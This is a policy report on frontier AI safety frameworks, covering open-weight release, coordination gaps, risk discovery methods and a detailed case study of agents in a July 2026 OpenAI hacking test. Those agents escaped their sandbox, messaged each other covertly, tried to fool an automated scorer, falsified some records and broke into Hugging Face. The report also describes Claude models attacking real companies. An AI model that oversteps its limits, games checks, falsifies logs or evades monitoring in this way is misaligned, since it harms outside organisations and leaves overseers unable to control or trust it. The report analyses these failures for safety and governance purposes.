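All of these responses depend on the developer still controlling the model. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy the model and run it on their own machines. The developer can withdraw the download and publish a safer version, but it cannot patch the existing copies, monitor them or suspend the people using them. Users can also train the refusals out of a copy. Theft of a closed model's weights creates the same problem.

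The developer therefore has to build in the safety margin before release. A developer that hosts its model can retest it when someone finds a better way of using it, and tighten the safeguards if necessary. If the weights are published, people keep finding improvements for as long as they use the copies, and the developer can't reverse the release, whatever later tests show. A model with published weights may therefore need a much larger margin than a hosted one.

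Developers can test a model before release as an attacker would modify it. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models for download in August 2025, it trained the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The modified model stayed below OpenAI's thresholds for High capability. This is much better evidence than a test of the model with its refusals intact, but it covers only the training methods OpenAI tried and the tools that existed then.

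Meta, which had released many of its models for download, committed in its February 2025 framework not to release a model it rated as high risk until safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate. For a downloadable model, only safeguards that survive further training should count towards that reduction. Filters on Meta's own servers would not cover copies run elsewhere. Removing dangerous material from the training data may last longer, though a determined user could try to restore the knowledge.

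A developer could also offer a model through its own service first and publish the weights only after months of real use. That delays the benefits of open release, which include independent research and freedom from a single company's decisions. But the developer can still correct mistakes during that period.

### Mengesha's coordination gap

Once a dangerous model is outside its developer's control, the response depends mostly on other people. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that frameworks neglect this. Even very reliable prevention will sometimes fail, and no single company or agency has authority over everything a response might involve. A cloud provider may need to cut off computing power while other developers check for the same flaw and a government warns hospitals. If these organisations do not know what the others will do, they may duplicate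 work, leave gaps or wait for one another.

Mengesha explains the neglect as a collective action problem: a company bears the cost of preparing for a crisis, but most of the benefit goes to others. Uncertainty makes this worse. In experiments based on climate change, people stopped contributing enough to avert a disaster when they did not know where the danger threshold was, even though they preferred to cooperate. Mengesha expects AI developers to behave similarly, because they disagree about which risks are unacceptable and cannot see how others plan to respond.

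One example in the paper is a model that copies itself out of its developer's systems but then fails to improve itself. The developer has lost control of the model, but there may be no immediate catastrophe, and Mengesha finds no explicit trigger or response for this case in current frameworks. Other fields have established procedures for ambiguous events. The International Health Regulations require countries to report possible health emergencies by set deadlines, and nuclear regulators share a scale for classifying accidents.

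Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and agencies would each file a plan stating what would trigger a response, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry would check for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Organisations with good plans might receive lighter regulation or access to public computing. Any organisation that failed to act on its own trigger could forfeit a bond.

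Mengesha acknowledges that organisations might file plans they cannot or will not carry out, and that companies might lobby to keep awkward scenarios off the list, but argues that imperfect coordination soon is better than perfect coordination later. That argument is persuasive for a small registry with regular exercises. It is less persuasive for the bond, because a company that could lose money by missing its trigger has a reason to file a vague trigger.

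OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, partly answers the criticism. The company now investigates failed safeguards whether or not they caused harm, and discloses them where possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and OpenAI also looks for incidents itself. It has also made some of its decision logic public, such as the rule that a research model's work stops if monitors find it on the internet. Mengesha wants companies to share this kind of rule.

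But these arrangements are mostly internal to OpenAI. If staff disagree about whether to disclose an incident, the company's own Safety Advisory Group decides. Disclosure after an incident also gives regulators and cloud providers little advance notice of what OpenAI will do or what help it will need. The account is therefore good evidence that OpenAI has improved its own response, but it does little to show that the coordination gap has closed.

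California's dispute with OpenAI suggests that the gap is still wide. In November 2026 the state sued the company over agents that had escaped from test environments. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. It also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages. These are one side's allegations, and a company facing a lawsuit has reason to limit what it hands over. The same incentive is a problem for Mengesha's registry, because a candid plan or incident report could later become evidence against the company that filed it.

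Public authorities may not be ready to respond either. California's Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports but lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. The federal government forced a withdrawal in June 2026, but it used export controls, which were designed for another purpose. A developer planning for a failed safeguard would have had little reason to expect that order and little way of knowing what would end it.

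## The July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Most of the safeguards in these frameworks apply to released models, but a model can also do damage while its developer is still testing it. In July 2026, without being told to, AI agents taking one of OpenAI's hacking tests escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was in force throughout, and the records are detailed enough to show where it did and didn't help.

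### What the agents did

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must attack a piece of software and capture a flag, a hidden string of characters, as proof of success. OpenAI wanted to find the limit of what its models could do, so it ran the test without the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in its products. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access.

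The agents ran on either GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, or an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork and never planned to release. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) attributed about 95% of the agents in the attack to the research model. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

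OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through an internal service that supplied them with software packages, and roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. In about five days they sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files.

Many of the agents had tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on this improvised message board came from those 198. The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, although OpenAI (2026) had at first described the attack as a hunt for test solutions. OpenAI's version of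 the scorer did not check how the flags were obtained, so the attack gained the agents nothing.

The agents got into Hugging Face using login credentials left exposed online and previously unknown flaws in the company's software. They ran commands on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories. They also used accounts on four other services.

Some agents refused to take part and called the attack unethical, but more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in, many after noting that it was outside their task. The damage was far below what OpenAI's framework counts as severe harm. However, the agents were pursuing a test score, and agents with the same access and a more destructive goal could have done much more harm to Hugging Face and its customers.

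### Eight weeks of warnings

The table combines dates from OpenAI's technical report on the incident with those in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission during training | An internal team noticed this and the messages in late May |
| 26 June | Gained administrator rights over the package service | |
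| 27 June | | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the test |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the package service until it failed | After another alert, OpenAI opened a security incident and took the service offline to rebuild it |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it |
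| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion |
| 19 July | Took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | A further alert led OpenAI to stop the tests |
| 20 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion |
| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed its involvement |

OpenAI had two weeks between the June alert and the break-in. The staff who investigated the alert correctly traced it to agents using the package service as a message board and as a route into the network. Eight days later, the leaders handling the security incident did not know about the message board or understand what the messages meant. They closed the route the agents had used, and the agents found another within about a day of the tests resuming.

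Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI did. It disclosed that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but it did not know which model the system used, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a worried customer, whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI, The Decoder reported.

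OpenAI was also slow to stop the agents after the alert of 19 July. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage and gained full control of a machine in the research cluster. Some of these agents ran on a third model, from the same family as Astra, so the problem was not limited to one unusual prototype.

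### Why the controls failed

A test of hacking ability has to run with some safeguards off. OpenAI's framework calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, because refusals would hide what the model can do. But each safeguard testers remove makes preventing harm depend more on the sandbox and the people monitoring the test.

OpenAI removed more safeguards than it needed to for an accurate measurement. Its products include instructions that tell a model to stay within bounds and a second model that can review risky actions before they happen, but neither was active in these tests. OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it had concentrated them on major training runs and internal coding, which it considered riskier. A monitor that only alerts staff doesn't lower a test score, so OpenAI didn't need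 to leave it out to get accurate results.

Good elicitation also made the tests more dangerous. OpenAI gave some agents far more reasoning tokens than its products allow, to find the limits of their ability. Agents that spent more effort on reasoning were more likely to join the message board. A developer that follows the usual advice to test with larger token budgets therefore needs stronger containment.

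The sandbox failed because of flaws that nobody at OpenAI knew about. Many sandboxes relied on the same package service, and until early July many also used the same credential for it. This led to a common-cause failure when the agents compromised the service, which defeated both the protection that kept them off the internet and the one that kept them isolated from each other.

In retrospective reviews, OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded the research model for cheating and for probing the systems around it, and that such probing became more common during one of the training runs. OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". The combination may have been rare, but OpenAI could expect to see impossible tasks, persistent agents and cheating again.

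### Two estimates made afterwards

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises surrounding systems during ExploitGym, and found that this tendency could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. If participation in the attack had fallen 100-fold, about 7 agents would have joined instead of 700. The attack would have been much weaker, though a single agent found the credentials that all the others used.

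OpenAI also estimated that its current reasoning monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It had tuned the monitors used in its retrospective reviews to catch this type of behaviour, so they could perform worse on unfamiliar kinds of misconduct. Staff had received much earlier warning in June, and the extra alert would have prevented the breach only if someone had acted on it.

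Both estimates come from OpenAI alone. The agreement with Wijk and colleagues excluded the effectiveness of safeguards and OpenAI's handling of the incident, the two subjects that matter most for judging its framework.

### What the framework required

OpenAI's 2025 framework has three main requirements for a model with High cybersecurity capability. The model must have security controls that meet the High standard. It must have safeguards against misuse before external release, a requirement that did not apply to a research prototype. For "large-scale internal deployment", it must also have safeguards against misalignment, meaning harm that the model causes on its own initiative.

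It is unclear whether that last duty covered these tests. Only a few OpenAI staff used the research model, which suggests a small deployment, but the tests launched tens of thousands of agents, and the framework's table of duties does not specify whether to count users or agents. OpenAI's technical report also does not state which level the research model had reached, although the model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

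If the duty did apply, OpenAI had five kinds of argument available to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm. It could argue that the model:

- cannot carry out tasks on its own
- has good values
- follows instructions
- is under effective oversight
- lacks the access it would need to do harm

The agents' conduct in July was evidence against all five, at least in this test environment.

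At the Critical level, the duty to halt further development applies whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. A model can reach this level by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. That is close to what happened, and OpenAI's own report says the agents attacked "hardened production environments". Safety experts took the incident as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached Critical, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*.

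The main argument against that reading is that the agents succeeded as a group. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents together reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. The threshold describes what a model can do, and it is unclear how it applies to hundreds of copies sharing their discoveries. A test that scores agents one at a time could place a model below Critical even if a large group of its copies could do Critical-level damage.

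OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. The Critical rule would have required roughly the same, but OpenAI did not say it was applying the rule. Two weeks later, it raised the possibility of Critical ability for the first time, in relation to Astra.

The framework's scope was partly at fault. Its strictest requirements begin once OpenAI has found or forecast that a model is at a certain capability level, which a developer often needs a test to determine. A new model may therefore take its first serious hacking test under protections chosen for a weaker model. OpenAI could close this gap by assuming during a test that the model already has the ability being tested.

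OpenAI also failed to apply rules it already had. In its framework, it promises to review its safeguards, which include sandboxing, whenever there is reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected. Agents had reached the internet in May and taken over an internal service in June, which was ample evidence that sandboxing was not working as expected. OpenAI had also foreseen this risk, having warned in writing about models getting around sandboxes.

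The failure to act on the warnings seems the more serious fault. A wider scope would have put better controls in place at the start, but even without one, OpenAI could have prevented the break-in by keeping the tests off after 5 July until someone had explained what the agents were doing. A rule that stopped any test in which a model left its sandbox would have helped with both problems, because on-call staff would not have had to judge whether the evidence was serious enough.

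### Pause, monitoring and the 30-minute rule

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July. It reported shutting down all work with the research model's family by 23 July, then found another version still running and shut that down on 29 July.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. Smaller training runs continued, and the largest planned run was still on hold in late August. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) notes that the pause covered only some aspects of training.

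The incident was only one reason for the pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, OpenAI stressed that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. It also had to consider Astra's hacking ability. Mowshowitz quotes a report by the journalist Alex Heath in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". The pause is good evidence that OpenAI will accept expensive delays when several worries coincide, but weaker evidence of what it would do after a failed safeguard alone. No rule in the framework set how long the pause should last or the conditions for ending it.

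The monitoring changes directly address what went wrong. OpenAI now monitors all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. This monitoring uses computation equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to run.

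OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, such as those for a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

This reverses the default in June, when the test kept running after staff confirmed that something was wrong. On 19 July, a pause 30 minutes after the alert would have come about two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. Even an hour's delay would probably have been short enough during the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents took about eleven and a half hours to get from first extracting confidential information from one of its servers to running their own commands there. Faster models will leave less time, and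 OpenAI is working on automatic shutdown for when nobody answers the page.

### Altered records

Monitoring also depends on accurate records. Wijk and colleagues reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of them, making it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. All the falsifications they noticed were small trials and were meant to deceive the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI's technical report says that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs or runs.

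The agents did little to disguise their reasoning, so a monitor that reads reasoning would have had an advantage over one that sees only actions. That advantage could disappear if agents learn that monitors check their reasoning as well as their actions.

Wijk and colleagues took no payment and spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact confidential material from their report. They had too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. That model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Their counts of agents and messages are probably sound, because they come from a large body of records that the team could partly cross-check, but their account of the agents' motives is less certain.

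### Similar cases at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude broke into real systems. The six runs affected three organisations, and the earliest dated from April.

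The cause was more mundane than at OpenAI. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environments, Claude did have access and did not have to defeat any barrier to get it.

The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company and carried on. It reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data.
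- Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, then talked itself out of the idea. It published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That fairly describes how Claude got online, but it fits Opus 4.7's decision to continue less well. In a later simulation of the Mythos 5 case, Anthropic found that newer models took harmful actions substantially less often, though still at "concerning rates", and only after stating that their surroundings were simulated.

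Anthropic found all three incidents within a day of starting its review. A similar search could presumably have found the first ones months earlier. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the weak point was a safety test that ran without the safeguards of a released product, which suggests that the gap in scope is not unique to OpenAI's framework.

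### The European inquiries

*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, October 2026) described the incidents as the first test of how those rules are enforced. The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information and was still assessing their replies on 6 December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission had not yet opened formal investigations but could do so before the end of the month. The companies could face fines of up to 3% of their yearly sales.

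Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers this kind of testing. Some argue that the Act's research exemption applies to it. If they are right, European law has much the same gap as OpenAI's 2025 framework, and a developer could run its most dangerous tests largely at its own discretion.

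## How developers look for risks outside their listed categories

The agents that broke into Hugging Face worked as a group, but OpenAI's thresholds describe what one model can do. This mismatch reflects a wider problem with frameworks. Developers set thresholds and build tests only for dangers they have already named, so the tests will miss any dangerous ability that developers haven't named.

Under its framework, Google DeepMind deems a model's risk acceptable for further development and release if the model reaches none of the listed capability levels, because such a model "should not possess the capabilities" to contribute substantially to severe harm. This reasoning holds only if the list covers every capability that could contribute substantially to such harm.

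### What the lists include and omit

| Risk | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | Google DeepMind (April 2026) | Anthropic (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Thresholds | Thresholds | Thresholds | Thresholds |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research list only | Listed, no thresholds of their own | Thresholds shared with chemical and biological | None |
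| Cyberattack | Thresholds | Thresholds | Threshold | None |
| Automated AI research | Thresholds | Part of loss of control | Thresholds | Threshold |
| Misalignment and loss of control | Research list only | Thresholds, mostly exploratory | Lower-level threshold for stealth | Threshold |
| Harmful manipulation | Removed | Listed as exploratory, no thresholds | Exploratory threshold | None |

A company may address a risk even where the table shows a gap. Anthropic, for instance, has safeguards against cyber misuse and deals with some other risks through its usage policy and legal compliance documents. But its Responsible Scaling Policy sets no level of hacking ability at which the cyber safeguards must become stronger.

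Developers can also list a risk without testing for it. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI, but its tests cover only AI research for now. The company considers AI research easier to assess and argues that automating it could quickly lead to the other threats.

The similarity between the companies' lists is weak evidence that they are nearly complete, because the companies did not draw them up independently. OpenAI says that Meta's framework informed its criteria for choosing categories, and Google DeepMind cites several other companies' frameworks as influences. If all the companies overlooked the same danger, comparing their lists would not reveal it.

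### Six ways of searching

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU Code of Practice that applies to the most advanced models, names all the methods below except structured hazard analysis.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended red-teaming | A model, its tools and testers with no fixed target | Examples of unexpected behaviour | Harms that need many users, many copies or months to develop |
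| Expert elicitation | Specialists' answers to interviews or panels | Possible routes to harm, often ranked | Risks that fall between specialisms |
| Forecasting | Trends in ability, cost and use | Likely dates for new abilities | Abilities that nobody is tracking |
| Monitoring of real use | Logs, complaints and public discussion | Patterns of misuse and failure | Rare events, and anything that must be stopped before release |
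| Incident databases | Reports of accidents and near misses | Known types of failure | Harms without a precedent, and failures that nobody reported |
| Structured hazard analysis | A diagram of the system and the people who control it | Ways in which control could fail | Anything missing from the diagram |

In ordinary red-teaming, testers try to make a model do a particular forbidden thing, while in open-ended red-teaming they explore and report whatever seems odd. Both usually involve a few people working with one copy of a model for hours or days, so neither is likely to reveal how a thousand copies would behave if they found a way to communicate.

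OpenAI discovered that danger by monitoring its models. In late May 2026, staff noticed that agents in training were exchanging messages, although OpenAI had not set up the training to look for secret cooperation between agents. The discovery came about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, but OpenAI still did not contain the agents in time.

Monitoring works best for common problems. If one conversation in a million shows a new kind of harm, staff who read 10,000 conversations at random have about a 1% chance of seeing it. Automated monitors can scan every conversation, but someone has to specify what counts as suspicious. User complaints help with harms that users can recognise, such as GPT-4o's excessive flattery in April 2025. They are less useful when the user is causing the harm.

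The EU's AI Office wants to make more use of this evidence. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, it met signatories of the Code in July 2026 to discuss how information from real use could support their risk assessments.

Expert panels can consider harms that have not happened yet, but they often aim for consensus, which is a poor goal when looking for unlisted risks. If nineteen experts name biological weapons and one names a risk nobody else has considered, the single answer is the one worth following up. A developer should keep the minority answers and not publish only the average.

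Forecasting has a similar limitation in practice. The Code asks companies to estimate when their models will pass the next risk level in each category where they have defined levels. This gives them time to prepare safeguards, but they will not find a new category by forecasting progress towards existing thresholds.

Incident reports help companies learn from one another. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched its own records and found three incidents it had missed. The Code also asks companies to consider near misses, in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Near misses are especially valuable for catastrophic risks because companies can learn from them before a catastrophe happens.

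Structured hazard analysis works backwards from a loss. In one version, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), engineers draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of a system. For every instruction a controller can give, they consider what would happen if the controller:

- failed to give it
- gave it when it was unsafe
- gave it too early, too late or in the wrong order
- stopped it too soon or kept it going too long

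They then work out how each of these could happen. In OpenAI's hacking tests, the on-call staff were one controller, and "stop the test" was one instruction they could give. An analyst would have had to consider what might happen if agents left the sandbox and staff did not give that instruction. The analyst could have identified this scenario, which is close to what happened on 27 June, without predicting the improvised message board.

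The diagram is the weak point, because an analyst might easily have left out the service that supplied software packages, which looked like routine infrastructure. General-purpose models are also hard to diagram because they have no fixed set of tasks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that most risk management standards for AI were written for narrow systems, before today's general-purpose models existed.

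### How a risk gets onto OpenAI's list

OpenAI has published the clearest rules for turning a discovered risk into a category with thresholds. It gathers evidence from its own research and, where appropriate, from outside experts, industry bodies and governments. If OpenAI concludes that a capability could cause severe harm, it may make that capability a Tracked Category, which has thresholds and required safeguards, or a Research Category, which is for risks that need more study.

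A Tracked Category has to meet all five of OpenAI's criteria. Nuclear and radiological weapons were in a tracked category in OpenAI's original 2023 framework, but the company moved them to the research list in 2025. It did not publish a verdict on each criterion, but its explanation suggests roughly how they apply to nuclear weapons:

- **Plausible:** A model might help with design, but the builder would still need fissile material and specialised equipment. The route to harm exists but has large physical obstacles.
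- **Measurable:** Much of the necessary expertise is classified, so OpenAI cannot fully study the risk outside a classified setting. This is the clearest failure.
- **Severe:** A nuclear explosion could easily exceed OpenAI's threshold of thousands of deaths.
- **Net new:** States have built nuclear weapons without AI. The criterion could still apply if AI allowed a smaller group to build one, or made it much cheaper.
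- **Immediate or irremediable:** The deaths would be both.

One of the worst outcomes on either list therefore has no threshold, largely because OpenAI cannot test for it properly. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse dangerous questions about weapons and tests those refusals. It could also use stand-in tests for classified material, an option the EU Code mentions, or ask government experts with security clearance to run the real tests and report only the result.

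For each research category, OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests, and to publish summaries where feasible. Its Safety Advisory Group receives periodic reviews and may recommend changes to the framework, and company leaders decide whether to make them. OpenAI has set no deadline for moving a risk to the tracked list and has named no finding that would move it there automatically. For a model that can copy itself and survive on its own, OpenAI lists making this a tracked category only as a "potential response".

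Which list a risk is on affects which safeguards OpenAI must have. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that cybersecurity is the only tracked category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. Acting alone for long periods is a research category, so a model could be very good at it without triggering these safeguards. OpenAI suggests requiring a misalignment report if such a model also reaches High or Critical in any tracked category, but only as a potential response.

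Google DeepMind says it keeps looking for new risk domains, using internal lists of risks, staff expertise and outside research. It does not publish criteria for adding one. Anthropic's policy requires each Risk Report to explain how the company chose which catastrophic risks to assess. Readers can therefore criticise the choice, but the policy does not specify criteria for making it.

### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

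Persuasion shows how much depends on the criteria. OpenAI (2023) made it one of four tracked categories and gave it a four-level scale:

| Level | Persuasive ability |
|---|---|
| Low | Comparable to a low-quality article |
| Medium | Comparable to typical human writing, or a conversation with a typical person |
| High | Comparable to someone able to change opinion across a country |
| Critical | Able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest |

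OpenAI could release a model only if its safeguards kept the risk at Medium or below.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed the persuasion category, mainly because persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. It also argued that many of the problems needed solutions across society, such as labels showing where online content came from. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

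A good argument for relying on investigations is that the harm from a propaganda campaign depends on who runs it, how many people it reaches and whether they trust the source. A test of one model before release measures none of these, but investigators may be able to spot a network of fake accounts.

A month earlier, lawmakers who had negotiated the EU's AI Act made the opposing argument. Their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) objected to a draft of the Code that made it voluntary to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy. It insisted that developers of the most powerful models must assess these risks, and gave election manipulation and foreign interference as examples. The letter was not about OpenAI's framework, but it identifies the weakness in OpenAI's reasoning. A manipulated election might kill nobody and have no clear financial cost, so a definition based on deaths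 and economic damage can exclude it however serious it is.

By contrast, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. It told Axios that it had developed new tests, including some with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Its threshold covers models that could systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, where severe harm could reasonably result. Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory and recommends only moderate security for such models, because the harm would develop more slowly and society could defend itself.

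OpenAI's 2023 rules required it to assess how persuasive a model was before releasing it, but its 2025 framework does not. Dropping the requirement is consistent with the company's definition of severe harm. Making persuasion a research category might have been a sensible and less drastic option, since OpenAI created those categories for abilities that do not meet all five criteria but could contribute to severe harm.

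OpenAI brought manipulation back as a named risk in its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, which has to meet European rules. OpenAI still considers monitoring after release a better approach than testing beforehand, and sets no threshold of persuasive ability at which it must add safeguards.

### The European procedure for finding other risks

Companies that sign the EU Code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. They must also search for others, in several steps:

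1. The company compiles a list of possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code suggests examples, including major accidents, damage to public mental health and concentration of power. The company must consider outside research, incidents, near misses, evidence from real use and relevant information from the AI Office or its scientific panel.
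2. It analyses the nature of each risk and what might cause it. The Code lists 37 possible sources, including a model's abilities, its tendencies and the way people use it.
3. It decides which of the risks are systemic. A systemic risk has to be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely.
4. For each systemic risk, it writes scenarios, estimates the probability and severity of harm, and decides whether the risk is acceptable.

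Unlike OpenAI's 2025 criteria, these steps do not exclude risks that nobody can measure yet. Developers must still judge whether such risks are acceptable. They must define measurable capability levels for the four mandatory risks, but for any other systemic risk they may use different criteria if capability levels are unsuitable.

However, the third step could remove many risks. Suppose a company worries that millions of people will become emotionally dependent on its chatbot. That is a risk to public mental health and could spread widely, but older and weaker models can also act as companions. The company could therefore drop the risk by arguing that it is not specific to the most advanced capabilities. That might be correct under the legal definition, but the harm to users would be no smaller.

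The lawmakers who wrote the letter got only part of what they wanted from the final Code. Companies must consider risks to democracy and fundamental rights when drawing up their lists, but of these, only manipulation is among the four risks they must always assess.

The Code also requires open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviours, but as part of analysing risks that a company has already identified. Testers looking into cyber risk might find something that belongs in a new category, and the company would then have to take it back to the first step. This should happen, because the Code asks companies to use relevant information about their models in that step, but it depends on the testers recognising that they have found something new.

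OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists only the four mandatory risks. The company may have considered others and rejected them for good reasons, but the framework does not name any. Publishing a list of rejected risks, with a sentence explaining each rejection, would take little effort and would let outsiders see whether a company had missed a risk or had considered and rejected it.

### Can anyone search for an unknown risk?

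In 2023, OpenAI described its list of tracked risks as "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised to keep looking for "unknown unknowns", dangers it had not yet thought of. Its 2025 framework has no section on these, although it provides for reviewing the tracked categories periodically or when OpenAI learns something significant.

One objection to searching for unknown risks is that it cannot work even in principle. Developers need a target to design a test, and some idea of what is suspicious to set up a monitor. A danger they can describe well enough to look for is no longer unknown. On this view, a company that claims to search for unknown risks is only searching for known ones that it has not yet listed.

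The usual reply is that most surprises were foreseen by someone, so it is worth searching widely for warnings. The July 2026 incident supports this. It surprised the people running the tests, but its main elements had already been described in writing. OpenAI had warned in its 2025 framework that models might get around sandboxes and monitoring. The Code's list of 37 sources of risk, which the Commission published a year before the attack, included the tendency of models to collude with one another.

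That reply is less reassuring than it sounds, because experts have made thousands of warnings, including many that came to nothing, and after any disaster people can find one that fits. Knowing afterwards that someone was right does not help a developer decide which warning to act on today. The examples also cover only past surprises, and more capable models may produce some that nobody predicted.

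The objection is right about dangers that nobody can imagine, but these are probably not the main problem for current frameworks. Before the July break-in, OpenAI already had the warnings it needed and failed to act on them, so more brainstorming would not have helped much.

Developers can also estimate how much a search has missed. Suppose two red teams work independently, and one finds 20 problems while the other finds 15, with 10 in common. If every problem is equally easy to find, the estimated total is

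20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together, the teams have found 25 different problems, so about five remain. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. This estimate will be too low if the teams think alike, because they will find the same problems and miss the same ones. It also doesn't show how serious the remaining five are. Still, a developer that did this would have some evidence of how complete its search was, which a list of discovered risks alone cannot provide.

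Some protections work without anyone identifying the danger in advance. A company can limit every new model's internet access, release it gradually and stop a test when the model does something staff cannot explain. These precautions would also slow harmless work, so developers have reason to keep them modest. They are most useful when a model is new and its developer knows least about what to look for.

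## Catch-all clauses and whether anyone can check them

A developer can also try to cover unidentified dangers with a catch-all clause, which promises to deal with any severe risk, whether or not the framework lists it. It is hard to prove that a developer has broken such a promise, because the developer can nearly always reply that it did not consider the risk severe. A precise promise, such as testing a model every three months, is easy to check but covers only what its author thought of.

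### Rules and standards

Lawyers know this as the choice between rules and standards. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard. Louis Kaplow, a law professor and economist, argued in *Rules versus Standards* (1992) that the two differ in when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule before people act, while a judge decides much of the content of a standard afterwards, when ruling on whether a particular driver went too fast.

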